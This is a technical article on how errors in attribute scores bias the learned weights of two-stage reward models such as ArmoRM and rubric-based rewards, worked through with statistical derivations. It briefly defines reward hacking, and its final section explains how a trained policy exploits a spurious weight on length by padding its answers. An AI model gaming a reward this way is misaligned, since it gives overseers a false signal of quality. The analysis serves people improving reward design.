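# Propagating uncertainty through staged reward model training

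## How a two-stage reward model is built and where its errors arise

A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt, as a substitute for human judgement. Developers use one because reinforcement learning requires a score for every response the language model writes during training, which is far more text than people could read. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. They then train the language model (the *policy*) to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

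Some reward models score responses in two stages. An *attribute predictor* scores the response on named qualities such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. An *aggregator* combines those scores into one reward, using weights that developers fit to human preferences. The attribute scores are estimates, and sometimes poor ones, but developers usually fit the aggregator as if the scores were exact. This can bias the weights and make the reward look more certain than it is.

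### The Bradley-Terry model

Preference data mostly come as pairs: one prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that the annotator preferred, and a response $y^-$ that lost. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit the model, developers minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the pairs. This amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a raw score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same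 prompt.

A single-stage reward model applies this loss directly. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, NVIDIA put one linear layer on top of a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained it on human preference pairs. The model outputs a score with no indication of what went into it.

That opacity is the main reason for naming attributes first. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example of a reward that owes 40% to helpfulness and 60% to length. If the parts are visible, a developer can spot the problem and reduce the weight on length. Wang and colleagues also object that many datasets start as absolute ratings and are later converted to pairwise preferences, which makes a pair rated 1 and 5 look exactly like a pair rated 2 and 3. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional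 Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, add that a large model fitted to preferences can learn accidental patterns in them, whereas a model with only a few weights on sensible attributes is much less able to do so. However, the designer has to guess the right attributes, and if people care about something that isn't on the list, no choice of weights will fully make up for it.

### Notation

Let $a(x,y)$ be the vector of true attribute values for a response, and $\hat a(x,y)$ the vector of predicted values. Attributes such as helpfulness can't be measured directly, so we can define the true value as the average rating that a large panel of trusted raters would give under a fixed set of instructions. The *measurement error* is $u = \hat a - a$.

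The attribute predictor learns from $n_1$ rated responses and the aggregator from $n_2$ preference pairs. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum, $r = w^\top \hat a$, and the usual fit chooses

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; -\frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2} \log \sigma\big(w^\top \Delta \hat a_i\big), \qquad \Delta \hat a_i = \hat a(x_i,y_i^+) - \hat a(x_i,y_i^-)$$

The goal is to estimate the weights on $\Delta a_i$, the differences in true attributes. Using the estimates $\Delta\hat a_i$ instead makes the inputs *generated regressors*, the econometric term for regression inputs that come from an earlier estimate.

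### ArmoRM, step by step

Wang and colleagues' 2024 model, ArmoRM, is now dated, but it is still the clearest example of the two-stage design, and their paper describes the data for both stages in enough detail to see where errors arise.

It starts from a backbone, a Llama-3 8B language model that an earlier project, with four of the same five researchers on it, had already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. The backbone reads the prompt and response and produces a feature vector $h(x,y)$, its hidden state at the last token. A linear layer then maps features to attributes, $\hat a = \hat\Theta^\top h$, and least squares sets its coefficients:

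$$\hat\Theta = \arg\min_\Theta \sum \big\| \Theta^\top h(x,y) - \text{ratings}(x,y) \big\|^2$$

The general recipe allows training the backbone too, but the team froze it, saved the features to disk and ran an ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

The 19 attributes, or *objectives*, come from eight datasets, with every rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. No response has all 19 ratings, and the loss skips the missing ones, so $n_1$ differs between attributes. UltraFeedback supplies about 240,000 examples for each of its five objectives, while one of the overall-quality scores has 13,000. HelpSteer's ratings come from 200 human annotators in the United States and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4, so Wang and colleagues kept the two datasets' "helpfulness" scores as separate attributes.

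Next comes a correction for length. Most of the predicted attributes rise with verbosity, and the aggregator can only assign non-negative weights, so it has no way to subtract the length effect by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract it beforehand:

$$\tilde a_j = \hat a_j - \lambda_j\, \hat a_{\text{verb}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_j \text{ chosen so that } \mathrm{Corr}(\tilde a_j, \hat a_{\text{verb}}) = 0$$

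They use the Spearman (rank) correlation and compute it on UltraFeedback.

It is easy to read past the $\lambda_j$, but they are estimates too. They depend on the reference dataset and on the fitted verbosity head, and all later training treats them as constants. Suppose the computed penalty is off by $\delta_j$ from the value that true attributes would give. The corrected attribute then carries an error of

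$$u_j - \lambda_j u_{\text{verb}} - \delta_j\, \hat a_{\text{verb}}$$

An error in the verbosity score carries into every attribute with a nonzero penalty, and an error in the penalty $\lambda_j$ adds an error that grows with predicted verbosity. Sampling noise in $\lambda_j$ is probably negligible with a reference set as large as UltraFeedback. The choice of dataset is a bigger concern, because the verbosity head was trained on 35,000 HelpSteer examples but has to score UltraFeedback responses, and zero correlation on UltraFeedback doesn't guarantee zero correlation on other data.

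The last step is the aggregator, a *gating network*. This small neural network takes the backbone's features for the prompt alone and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one, so that a dangerous request can put more weight on safety and a maths question more on correctness. The reward is $R = w(x)^\top \tilde a$, and the training loss is Bradley-Terry with an extra scale factor $\beta$:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big)\Big]$$

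The backbone and the attribute layer stay frozen, so training on the preference data, roughly a million pairs from ten datasets, adjusts only the gating network and $\beta$.

The scale factor $\beta$ is needed because the ratings run from 0 to 1 and the weights sum to one, so two rewards seldom differ by much. Without it, even a gap of 1 would mean only 73% confidence. Wang and colleagues start $\beta$ at 100, so a difference of 0.01 in reward moves the predicted preference from 50% to 73%. An error of 0.01 is small for a regression that predicts ratings on a five-point scale.

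ArmoRM ranked responses well. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners, it scored 89.0, against 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. It was weaker on the hard chat comparisons, where it scored 76.8 against the larger model's 87.1. But ranking accuracy is a limited check, because a reward can order most pairs correctly with weights that are quite wrong, particularly when the attributes are as correlated as these.

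The two stages also share data. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback, CodeUltraFeedback and two smaller datasets provide ratings for the first stage and preference pairs for the second, and at least UltraFeedback's pairs are derived from the same ratings. If GPT-4 overrated a response, the error pushes the attribute head's predictions upwards and also makes that response more likely to be labelled as preferred in its pair. The two samples are therefore not independent, which complicates the standard corrections for a two-stage fit.

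### Prompted scores and rubrics

Compositional preference models replace the fitted attribute heads with a prompted language model. Go and colleagues wrote 13 questions about a response, such as whether it is factual, readable or too long, and had either GPT-3.5 or the much smaller Flan-T5-XL answer each with a number. They standardised the scores, took the difference between the two responses' scores in each pair, and fitted a logistic regression using the loss from the notation above plus a regularisation term. They also included response length as a fourteenth feature, so the aggregator has 14 coefficients.

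An experiment by Go and colleagues shows how first-stage error can go undetected. They fitted two copies of the model on separate halves of the preference data, 10,000 pairs each. One copy then picked the best of up to 256 responses, and they compared both copies' scores for that response. The compositional copies agreed far more closely than two standard reward models did. They interpret this as robustness to noise in data sampling, which is fair for the 14 coefficients. But both copies used the same language model with the same prompts. If GPT-3.5 overrates confident-sounding answers for factuality, both copies inherit the mistake, and their agreement doesn't reveal it.

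Replacing Flan-T5-XL with GPT-3.5 as the language model changed the coefficients but mostly preserved their order. With Claude 2 as the judge, the responses that the two-stage model selected beat a randomly chosen one 81% of the time instead of 74% on one dataset, and 67% instead of 58% on the other. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single trial.

Rubric rewards go further and turn the attributes into a checklist, often a fresh one for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. A second language model, the *judge*, marks each criterion as met ($\hat a_j = 1$) or not ($\hat a_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

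$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, \hat a_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand rather than estimating them: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating, which performed best overall. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the criterion-by-criterion version *pointwise rubric judging* and lets the judge return a soft score instead of a yes or no.

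OpenAI's rule-based rewards combine a prompted judge with fitted weights. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) asked a grader model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a refusal contains judgmental language, and used the probability of "yes" as a feature. They then fitted linear weights on about 20 features per type of request, so that the rule-based score plus an ordinary reward model's score would rank synthetic responses correctly. Unusually, they also measured the accuracy of the first stage. On 518 completions that researchers had labelled by hand, mean grader accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest model, which is worse than chance, to 94% for the largest. Even the 94% is probably slightly too high, because the team had tuned the grader's prompts on the same completions.

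### What is in use in 2026

Rubrics have largely become the preferred way to grade responses. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training after pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models altogether. It instead uses rubric-guided data with a *generative reward model*, which reasons in text before it gives a score, and the policy itself serves as this reward model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) similarly replaced the Bradley-Terry model of the first version with a generative one that reasons about two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. NVIDIA's stated reason, in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), is that generative reward models generalise better and lower the risk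 of reward hacking, where a policy finds responses that score well without being good.

Designs closer to ArmoRM are still used for narrower tasks. The reward model in *IntelliAsk* (2026) scores research questions using a frozen 20-billion-parameter language model and one small head per objective. The heads are trained on human annotations.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general rubric reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores, the same form as $w^\top \hat a$. The methods it lists range from plain weighted sums to learned aggregation. If a designer sets the weights by hand, errors in the scores still pass straight into the reward, but there is no second-stage fit to bias. The full statistical problem arises only when someone fits the weights to preferences, as some rubric methods do.

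### Three places where error enters

Write the attribute predictor as a function $f_\theta$, with fitted parameters $\hat\theta$. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters it would reach with unlimited ratings of the same kind. The measurement error then splits in two:

$$\hat a - a = \underbrace{\big(f_{\hat\theta} - f_{\theta^*}\big)}_{\text{limited rating data}} + \underbrace{\big(f_{\theta^*} - a\big)}_{\text{error on each response}}$$

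**Limited rating data.** Ordinary least-squares theory gives a rough estimate of this error. If a head has $p$ coefficients and is fitted to $n_1$ ratings, the variance of its fitted values, averaged over the training responses, is about $p/n_1$ times the variance of the noise in the ratings. It is somewhat larger on new responses. With the 4,096 features from Llama-3 8B, the ratio $p/n_1$ is under 2% for an ArmoRM attribute with 240,000 ratings and above 30% for the one with 13,000. All responses share this error because the same $\hat\theta$ scores every preference pair. Increasing the number of pairs, $n_2$, therefore does not average it out, and only more ratings reduce it.

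A prompted judge has no fitted $\hat\theta$, but the choice of judge is still a source of uncertainty. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same rubrics with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores. An aggregator fitted to one judge's marks does not capture that spread.

**Error on each response.** Even with unlimited ratings, a linear layer on frozen features will miss some of what raters see, and a judge will misread some answers. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, offer a neat way to describe this for rubrics. In the notation used here, with $a_j$ equal to 1 if the response truly meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, the judge's score is

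$$\hat a_j = \alpha_j + \gamma_j a_j + \varepsilon_j$$

The offset $\alpha_j$ cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The *gain* $\gamma_j$ is how much higher, on average, the judge scores responses that meet the criterion than responses that don't, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the remaining error on a particular response. A perfect yes-or-no judge would have a gain of 1 on every criterion. For Mistral-7B as judge, Fan and colleagues found an average gain of 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 across criteria. They compute gains within groups of candidate responses, so some of that spread will be sampling noise, but probably not all of it. Both the gains and the remaining errors distort the fitted weights.

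**The preference data can differ from the rating data.** Least squares with an intercept makes the errors average zero and uncorrelated with the features over the training responses, but these properties may not hold on other responses. About a third of ArmoRM's preference pairs come from three datasets (SHP, HH-RLHF and a set of maths solutions) that contributed no ratings, yet the heads for code readability and code style score all of them. Mu and colleagues' method has a subtler version of this problem. They used the grader, along with other filters, to check that each synthetic response had the intended traits, and generated a new one if it didn't. The weights are therefore fitted to responses on which the grader tends to be right, but are then used on whatever the policy writes.

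These three errors can also be classified using the standard terms for uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels, such as when two careful raters disagree about the same answer, and more data won't remove it. The errors from limited ratings and from a shift are both epistemic, though only ratings of the right kind of response will reduce the error from a shift. The error on each response is a mixture, because a better predictor would remove some of it, but a single rating or sampled verdict from a judge is also noisy.

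The distinction matters because a reward model can estimate one kind of uncertainty without the other. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, rebuilt ArmoRM so that each attribute head predicts a distribution of ratings and the aggregator mixes these into a distribution of rewards. The attribute heads are again frozen while the gating network trains. The rebuilt model scored 91.2 on the four main RewardBench categories, against 90.8 for ArmoRM. Dorka states that the method models aleatoric uncertainty. The width of the predicted distribution reflects how much ratings vary for similar responses, so it would be much the same whether a head had learned from 13,000 ratings or 240,000.

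## How errors in attribute scores bias the learned weights

Noise in an attribute score lowers the weight that an aggregator learns for that attribute and shifts weight onto correlated attributes. More preference data makes the learned weights more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

The algebra is easiest in ordinary linear regression, so suppose for now that annotators give each response one overall score $s$ and the aggregator predicts $s$ from the attribute scores. Pairs and the logistic curve come later.

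### One noisy attribute

Take a single attribute with $s = wa + e$, where $e$ is whatever else affects the overall score. The aggregator has only $\hat a = a + u$, and the measurement error $u$ is independent of both $a$ and $e$. With plenty of data, the fitted weight approaches

$$\hat w \;\to\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat a, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat a)} = w\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(u)} = wL$$

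The error adds to the variance of the score but not to its covariance with $s$, so the weight shrinks towards zero. This is *attenuation*, and the factor $L$ is the score's *reliability*, the share of its variance that comes from the true value. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) gives examples of the size of this effect. The weight loses 1% if the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the spread in true values, 10% if it is a third, and half if the two are equal. Noise in $s$ does not shrink the weight, because positive and negative errors in the outcome average out.

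*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for an index that economists build from newspapers, the share of a month's articles that contain certain terms. With fewer articles, the share is noisier and the attenuation is stronger. The same structure arises when a language model judge answers the same yes-or-no question $k$ times. If its probability of answering "yes" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across responses, the share of "yes" answers has a reliability of $k/(k+2)$, which is 1/3 for one answer, 2/3 for four and 5/6 for ten.

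Repeated sampling removes only the judge's own randomness, though. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) separates this kind of measurement noise from *model error*, the difference between the fitted model's output and the right model's output. If the judge scores "correctness" by the wrong standard, the same error will affect all ten scores.

### Several attributes

With several attributes, let $\Sigma_a$ be the covariance matrix of the true values and $\Sigma_u$ that of the errors. If the errors are independent of the true values and of $e$, the fitted weights approach

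$$\hat w \;\to\; (\Sigma_a + \Sigma_u)^{-1}\,\Sigma_a\, w$$

Without error this is just $w$. With error, each fitted weight is in general a blend of all the true ones.

Suppose people value helpfulness with a true weight of 1 and don't care about length at all, so its true weight is 0. Both attributes have variance 1 and they correlate at 0.5, because helpful answers tend to be longer. Length is easy to measure exactly, but the helpfulness score carries independent error with variance 0.5. Then

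$$\hat w \to \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The aggregator now rewards length that nobody values. Three extra standard deviations of length earn as much as a full point of measured helpfulness.

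Length gets a weight of 0.2 because the helpfulness score misses part of the true helpfulness, and longer responses tend to have more of the missing part. Length is therefore a second, indirect measure of helpfulness. The helpfulness score's weight of 0.6 is lower than its reliability, which is $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$, because true helpfulness varies less among responses of equal length (its variance is 0.75 instead of 1) while the noise stays the same. This gives a weight of $0.75/1.25 = 0.6$.

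The stronger the correlation, the worse the spillover:

| Correlation between helpfulness and length | Fitted weight on helpfulness | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

In the last row, the attribute with no value gets more than twice the weight of the one that people care about.

Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, give the general formula for the weight that a worthless second attribute picks up from the first:

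$$\hat w_2 \;\to\; w_1\,\frac{\Sigma_{a,12}\,\Sigma_{u,11} - \Sigma_{a,11}\,\Sigma_{u,12}}{\det(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_u)}$$

The second term in the numerator accounts for correlation between the errors, which is likely when one judge scores every attribute and a polished answer raises all the scores. Correlated errors can make the spillover negative. If both scores have an error variance of 0.5 and the errors correlate at 0.8, with everything else as in the worked example, the worthless attribute gets a weight of about −0.10. ArmoRM's length correction probably also creates correlated errors, because it spreads errors in the verbosity score to the other scores.

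Spillover can also reverse the sign of a real preference. In the worked example, the fitted weight on length is always 0.2 above the true one, so if people mildly disliked length, with a true weight of −0.1, the aggregator would reward it at +0.1. Brunner and Austin simulated a harsher case, with a correlation of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 for the first variable. The true weight on the second variable had to be below about −0.76 for the fit to usually give it the right sign.

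Brunner and Austin give a real example from the early evaluations of Head Start, an American preschool programme. These suggested that children in its shorter summer version did worse on a test than children who never attended, even after the analysts adjusted for socioeconomic status. The analysts had measured socioeconomic status with error, so the adjustment was incomplete. Later analyses that modelled the error ruled out any harm.

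A significance test offers little protection against this bias. Brunner and Austin simulated 75 million datasets with two explanatory variables, the second of which had no effect, and tested the second at the 5% level. In some of the simulations, both variables had a reliability of 0.90, which is high for a human rating, and the first explained half the variance in the outcome. When these variables were as strongly correlated as the simulations allowed, the test wrongly found an effect in 16% of datasets with 50 observations and in 99% of those with 1,000. When they were uncorrelated, the rate stayed near 5% throughout. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, similarly found the highest error rates with large samples and moderate reliability. Preference datasets can have a million pairs, so a highly significant weight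 on length is very weak evidence that people value length.

### Why pairs make it worse

An aggregator trained on preference pairs learns only from differences between two responses' scores, and differences are usually less reliable than the scores themselves. Let each score have variance $V$ and reliability $L$, let the two responses' scores correlate at $r$, and let their errors be independent. The difference has variance $2V(1-r)$, of which $2V(1-L)$ is noise. Its reliability is therefore

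$$1-\frac{1-L}{1-r} = \frac{L-r}{1-r}$$

Subtracting one response's attribute scores from the other's cancels whatever the two have in common, but not the noise. On an easy question, for example, both answers are probably correct, so their correctness scores differ mainly because of error.

| Correlation $r$ | Reliability of the difference when $L = 0.9$ | Reliability of the difference when $L = 0.8$ |
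|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Errors in attribute scores affect comparisons between similar responses the most, and two samples from the same language model are often similar. Reliability measured across a broad mix of prompts and models can therefore be high even when the aggregator's inputs are mostly noise.

The bias in the worked example grows in the same way. Suppose that the two responses in a pair share half of the variance in each attribute and half of the covariance between them. The true differences then have the same covariance matrix as before, but the noise variance in the helpfulness difference doubles to 1. The fitted weights become 0.43 for measured helpfulness and 0.29 for length, so the weight on length rises from one-third to two-thirds of the weight on measured helpfulness.

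The formula underestimates the reliability of the difference when the two errors are positively correlated. If a judge scores every answer to a prompt too high by the same amount, that error cancels in the difference, like the offset in Fan and colleagues' description of rubric judges. When the errors correlate as strongly as the scores do, the difference is exactly as reliable as a single score.

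### Noisy readings and conditional means

So far the error has been independent of the true value, as with a thermometer that reads a little high or low at random. This is *classical error*, and a noisy verdict from a prompted judge is roughly of this kind. A regression head produces something else. Least squares returns an estimate of the average rating for responses with the same features, so the head's scores vary less than the true values do. The true value is then the prediction plus a leftover:

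$$a = \hat a + v, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v \mid \hat a] = 0$$

Statisticians call this *Berkson error*. Because the leftover is unrelated to the prediction, a linear aggregator recovers the right weight:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat a, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat a)} = \frac{w\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat a, \hat a + v)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat a)} = w$$

*Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning* describes machine learning models as typically predicting too high for low values and too low for high ones. The right amount of this compression keeps the weight correct when the prediction is later used as a regression input, even though it looks like a defect. Too much compression, for instance from heavy regularisation, inflates the weight. If the scores vary only 80% as much as the conditional mean, the weight comes out 25% too high.

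In *Berkson Error*, Arslan (2026) simulated classical and Berkson error with a true weight of 0.8. Across 1,000 runs, the estimated weight averaged 0.54 under classical error and 0.80 under Berkson error.

With several attributes, the condition is stricter because each leftover must be unrelated to every attribute score, including those for other attributes. Arslan tested this with two attributes that correlated at 0.5 and had true weights of 0.6 and 0.4. When each attribute was predicted only from its own evidence, the fitted weights averaged 0.67 and 0.53. The 95% intervals contained the true first weight in 20% of runs and the true second weight in none. When both predictions used all the evidence, the weights averaged 0.60 and 0.40, and the intervals contained the true weights at about the stated 95% rate.

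This favours ArmoRM's design. All its heads are linear regressions on the same features, so with unlimited ratings from one population, each head's residual would be uncorrelated with every feature and hence with every other head's score. A judge that answers 13 separate questions lacks this property, because its scores are raw measurements that have not been shrunk towards a conditional mean.

Arslan concludes that people who use predictions as regression inputs needn't correct the weights, and that a correction designed for classical error would do harm. Battaglia and colleagues warn that treating machine-generated variables as data biases the results, and *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) also warns of considerable biases. They disagree mostly about which case is typical. Arslan's argument holds if the score is the conditional mean of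 the true attribute in the aggregator's training data. A developer can check this by regressing each attribute's trusted ratings on all the predicted scores together. The coefficient should be one on that attribute's own score and zero on the others.

Real heads fall between the two types. In *Measurement error in two-stage analyses, with application to air pollution epidemiology*, Szpiro and Paciorek (2012) split the error in a first-stage prediction into a part that resembles Berkson error and a part that resembles classical error. For a reward model, the classical-like part comes mainly from having too few ratings. For the ArmoRM head with the fewest ratings, this part has at least 30% of the variance of the rating noise. If the rating noise has as much variance as the signal the head can pick up, the classical-like part alone would cut a linear weight by about a quarter ($1/1.3 \approx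 0.77$). The weights on the heads with the most ratings would shrink by under 2%.

### What changes in a logistic aggregator

An aggregator fitted to preferences uses the logistic curve, and there even perfect Berkson error has an effect. The leftovers make the true reward gap uncertain, so the observed preferences look less decisive than the true weights would imply. If the leftover in the reward difference, $w^\top \Delta v$, is normal with constant variance $\tau^2$, a standard approximation gives

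$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{w^\top \Delta\hat a}{\sqrt{1+\pi\tau^2/8}}\right)$$

All the weights shrink by the same proportion, about 15% when $\tau^2 = 1$. Their ratios stay the same, so the reward ranks responses in the same order. In ArmoRM, the weights must sum to one, so the scale factor $\beta$ would shrink instead.

If the heads make larger errors on long technical answers than on short chatty ones, $\tau^2$ varies, so the shrinkage differs between them and the ratios change too. Oraby, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression*, offer some evidence that comparisons within groups are difficult. They simulated brain tumours among 813 Canadians whose exposure to magnetic fields was inferred from their jobs. In ordinary logistic regression, their adjustment for Berkson error left negligible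 bias. In conditional logistic regression, which compares each case with controls from the same group, neither the adjustment nor any of the simpler substitutes gave accurate estimates. With one case and one control per group, conditional logistic regression has the same likelihood as the Bradley-Terry model. But their exposures were skewed and their groups could hold many controls, so the size of the bias probably doesn't carry over to reward models.

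Classical error does at least as much damage here as in linear regression. When Brunner and Austin repeated their test with a logistic model, 250 observations and a correlation of 0.9, they wrongly found an effect for the variable that had none in 957 of 1,000 datasets. With normally distributed attributes and errors, the weights in the worked example keep their 3-to-1 ratio, but both shrink by roughly another 5%. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) notes that, in general, the bias depends on the shape of the link function and the size of the error, so the linear formulas are only a guide.

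### How the protection fails

A conditional mean depends on the population it is taken over, so a regression head that predicts one can become biased when the data shift. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* contrasts conditional means with the readings of an ideal classical instrument, which suit any population because one person's reading doesn't depend on who else is in the study. Suppose that well-formatted answers in the rating data are usually correct, so the correctness head learns to score formatting. On a set of maths solutions that are all well formatted, whether right or wrong, its predictions are weak evidence of correctness. If true correctness rises by only half a point for each predicted point, the learned weight on correctness is also halved, and the weights on correlated attributes shift to make up some of the difference.

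Szpiro and Paciorek derive conditions under which the two stages are compatible, so that the second stage converges on the right answer, and stress that these conditions matter for study design. For a reward model, the safest design collects attribute ratings on the same kinds of prompts and responses as the preference pairs, a standard that ArmoRM's data only partly meet.

**Label-dependent error.** The derivations also assume that the error in a score has no connection with the preference label beyond the true attributes. *Writing a discussion section* gives a medical example. If people with lung cancer over-report symptoms of depression, perhaps to express a need for care, depression will look more strongly linked to cancer than it is. In the notation above, if the score's error has covariance $\kappa$ with the unexplained part of the outcome, then

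$$\hat w \to \frac{w\,\mathrm{Var}(a)+\kappa}{\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

If the true weight is zero, the attribute variance is 1, the error variance is 0.5 and $\kappa = 0.3$, the fitted weight is 0.2. In this case the bias can be upward, and an irrelevant attribute can gain weight even if it doesn't correlate with a useful one.

Reward models are quite vulnerable to this because the same model often supplies both the attribute scores and the preference labels, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. The preference labels then appear to confirm any mistakes the head has learned from GPT-4. The resulting weights may describe GPT-4's preferences very well, but GPT-4 data alone can't show whether they describe people's preferences.

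### Do labelled heads measure what their labels say?

This matters more if attribute scores are poor or strongly correlated, and there is evidence for both. ArmoRM needed its length correction because most of its scores rose with verbosity.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined ArmoRM's internals with about 695 pairs from RewardBench, assigning each of four qualities (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) a direction in the model's feature space and measuring the cosines between them. A cosine of 0 means two directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. ArmoRM's cosines ranged from 0.341 to 0.954, so at least two qualities had nearly the same direction. The range for Skywork, a reward model with a single output score, was 0.534 to 0.917. Naming the attributes in ArmoRM seems to have only partly separated some of them. Cosines between directions aren't correlations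 between scores, but if two scores had a correlation near 0.95, the spillover would be severe.

Nadaf also built directions for six concepts, including helpfulness and verbosity, from contrasting examples. None had a cosine above 0.08 with ArmoRM's reward direction, while the best match in Skywork was 0.34. Because the comparison used the average of ArmoRM's 19 heads, it can't show whether the helpfulness head tracks helpfulness. However, the layers that contributed most to the reward differed between qualities much more in ArmoRM than in Skywork, which suggests that ArmoRM does process qualities such as safety and correctness somewhat differently.

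Nadaf split a reward into the contributions of each layer and found that these did not predict the effect of swapping a layer's activity between the preferred and rejected responses. The average rank correlation for ArmoRM was −0.03, although this test used only one pair per quality. A breakdown that adds up exactly to the reward can still be a poor guide to causes, and the same caution applies to a list of attribute scores multiplied by their weights.

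A "safety" head could predict ordinary preference pairs accurately by measuring general quality, because the winning response is often better in several ways at once. A better test of whether a head measures its named attribute would use pairs that trusted raters consider equal on everything except that attribute, and check whether the head picks the winner more often than the other heads do.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained an attribute model and a single-score model separately and combined their outputs. The combined reward was worse at choosing the best of many responses than the single-score model alone, and they attribute this to the weak attribute model. An aggregator fitted to preferences would probably have given the weaker scores less weight. This attenuation is useful, and the best argument for leaving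 biased weights uncorrected is based on it.

### Biased weights can be the best predictors

A reward model is meant to predict which responses people will prefer, and when the attribute scores are noisy, the biased weights do this better than the true ones. In the worked example, weights of 0.6 on the helpfulness score and 0.2 on length predict true helpfulness with a mean squared error of 0.30, compared with 0.50 when the true weights of 1 and 0 are applied to the same noisy scores. The error is lower because length carries information about helpfulness that the noisy helpfulness score lacks.

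This argument is correct as long as the pattern of errors and correlations stays the same. In best-of-$n$ sampling, for example, the reward model picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses from a fixed language model. If those responses come from the same distribution as the preference data, the biased weights of 0.6 and 0.2 still give the best linear estimate for each one, and picking the highest is a sensible rule. The argument also holds under some changes in distribution. If length stopped correlating with helpfulness and nothing else changed, the biased weights would have an error of 0.38, compared with 0.50 for the true weights.

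Training a policy is different because the policy changes the responses in whatever direction raises the reward. Length was useful evidence only because longer responses in the original data tended to be more helpful. Once the policy learns to pad its answers, that is no longer true, but the reward still gives length a weight of 0.2. Suppose the penalty for drifting from the starting model grows with the square of the change in each attribute, and that a change in length adds a tenth as much penalty as an equal change in helpfulness. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.2 on length, just over half of the policy's total penalty comes from changes in length. Helpfulness improves 31% less than it would at the same total penalty under a reward that ignored length.

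A developer who only wants to rank existing responses can reasonably keep the biased weights, but training against the reward requires either weights that reflect what people value or attribute scores accurate enough to keep the bias small.

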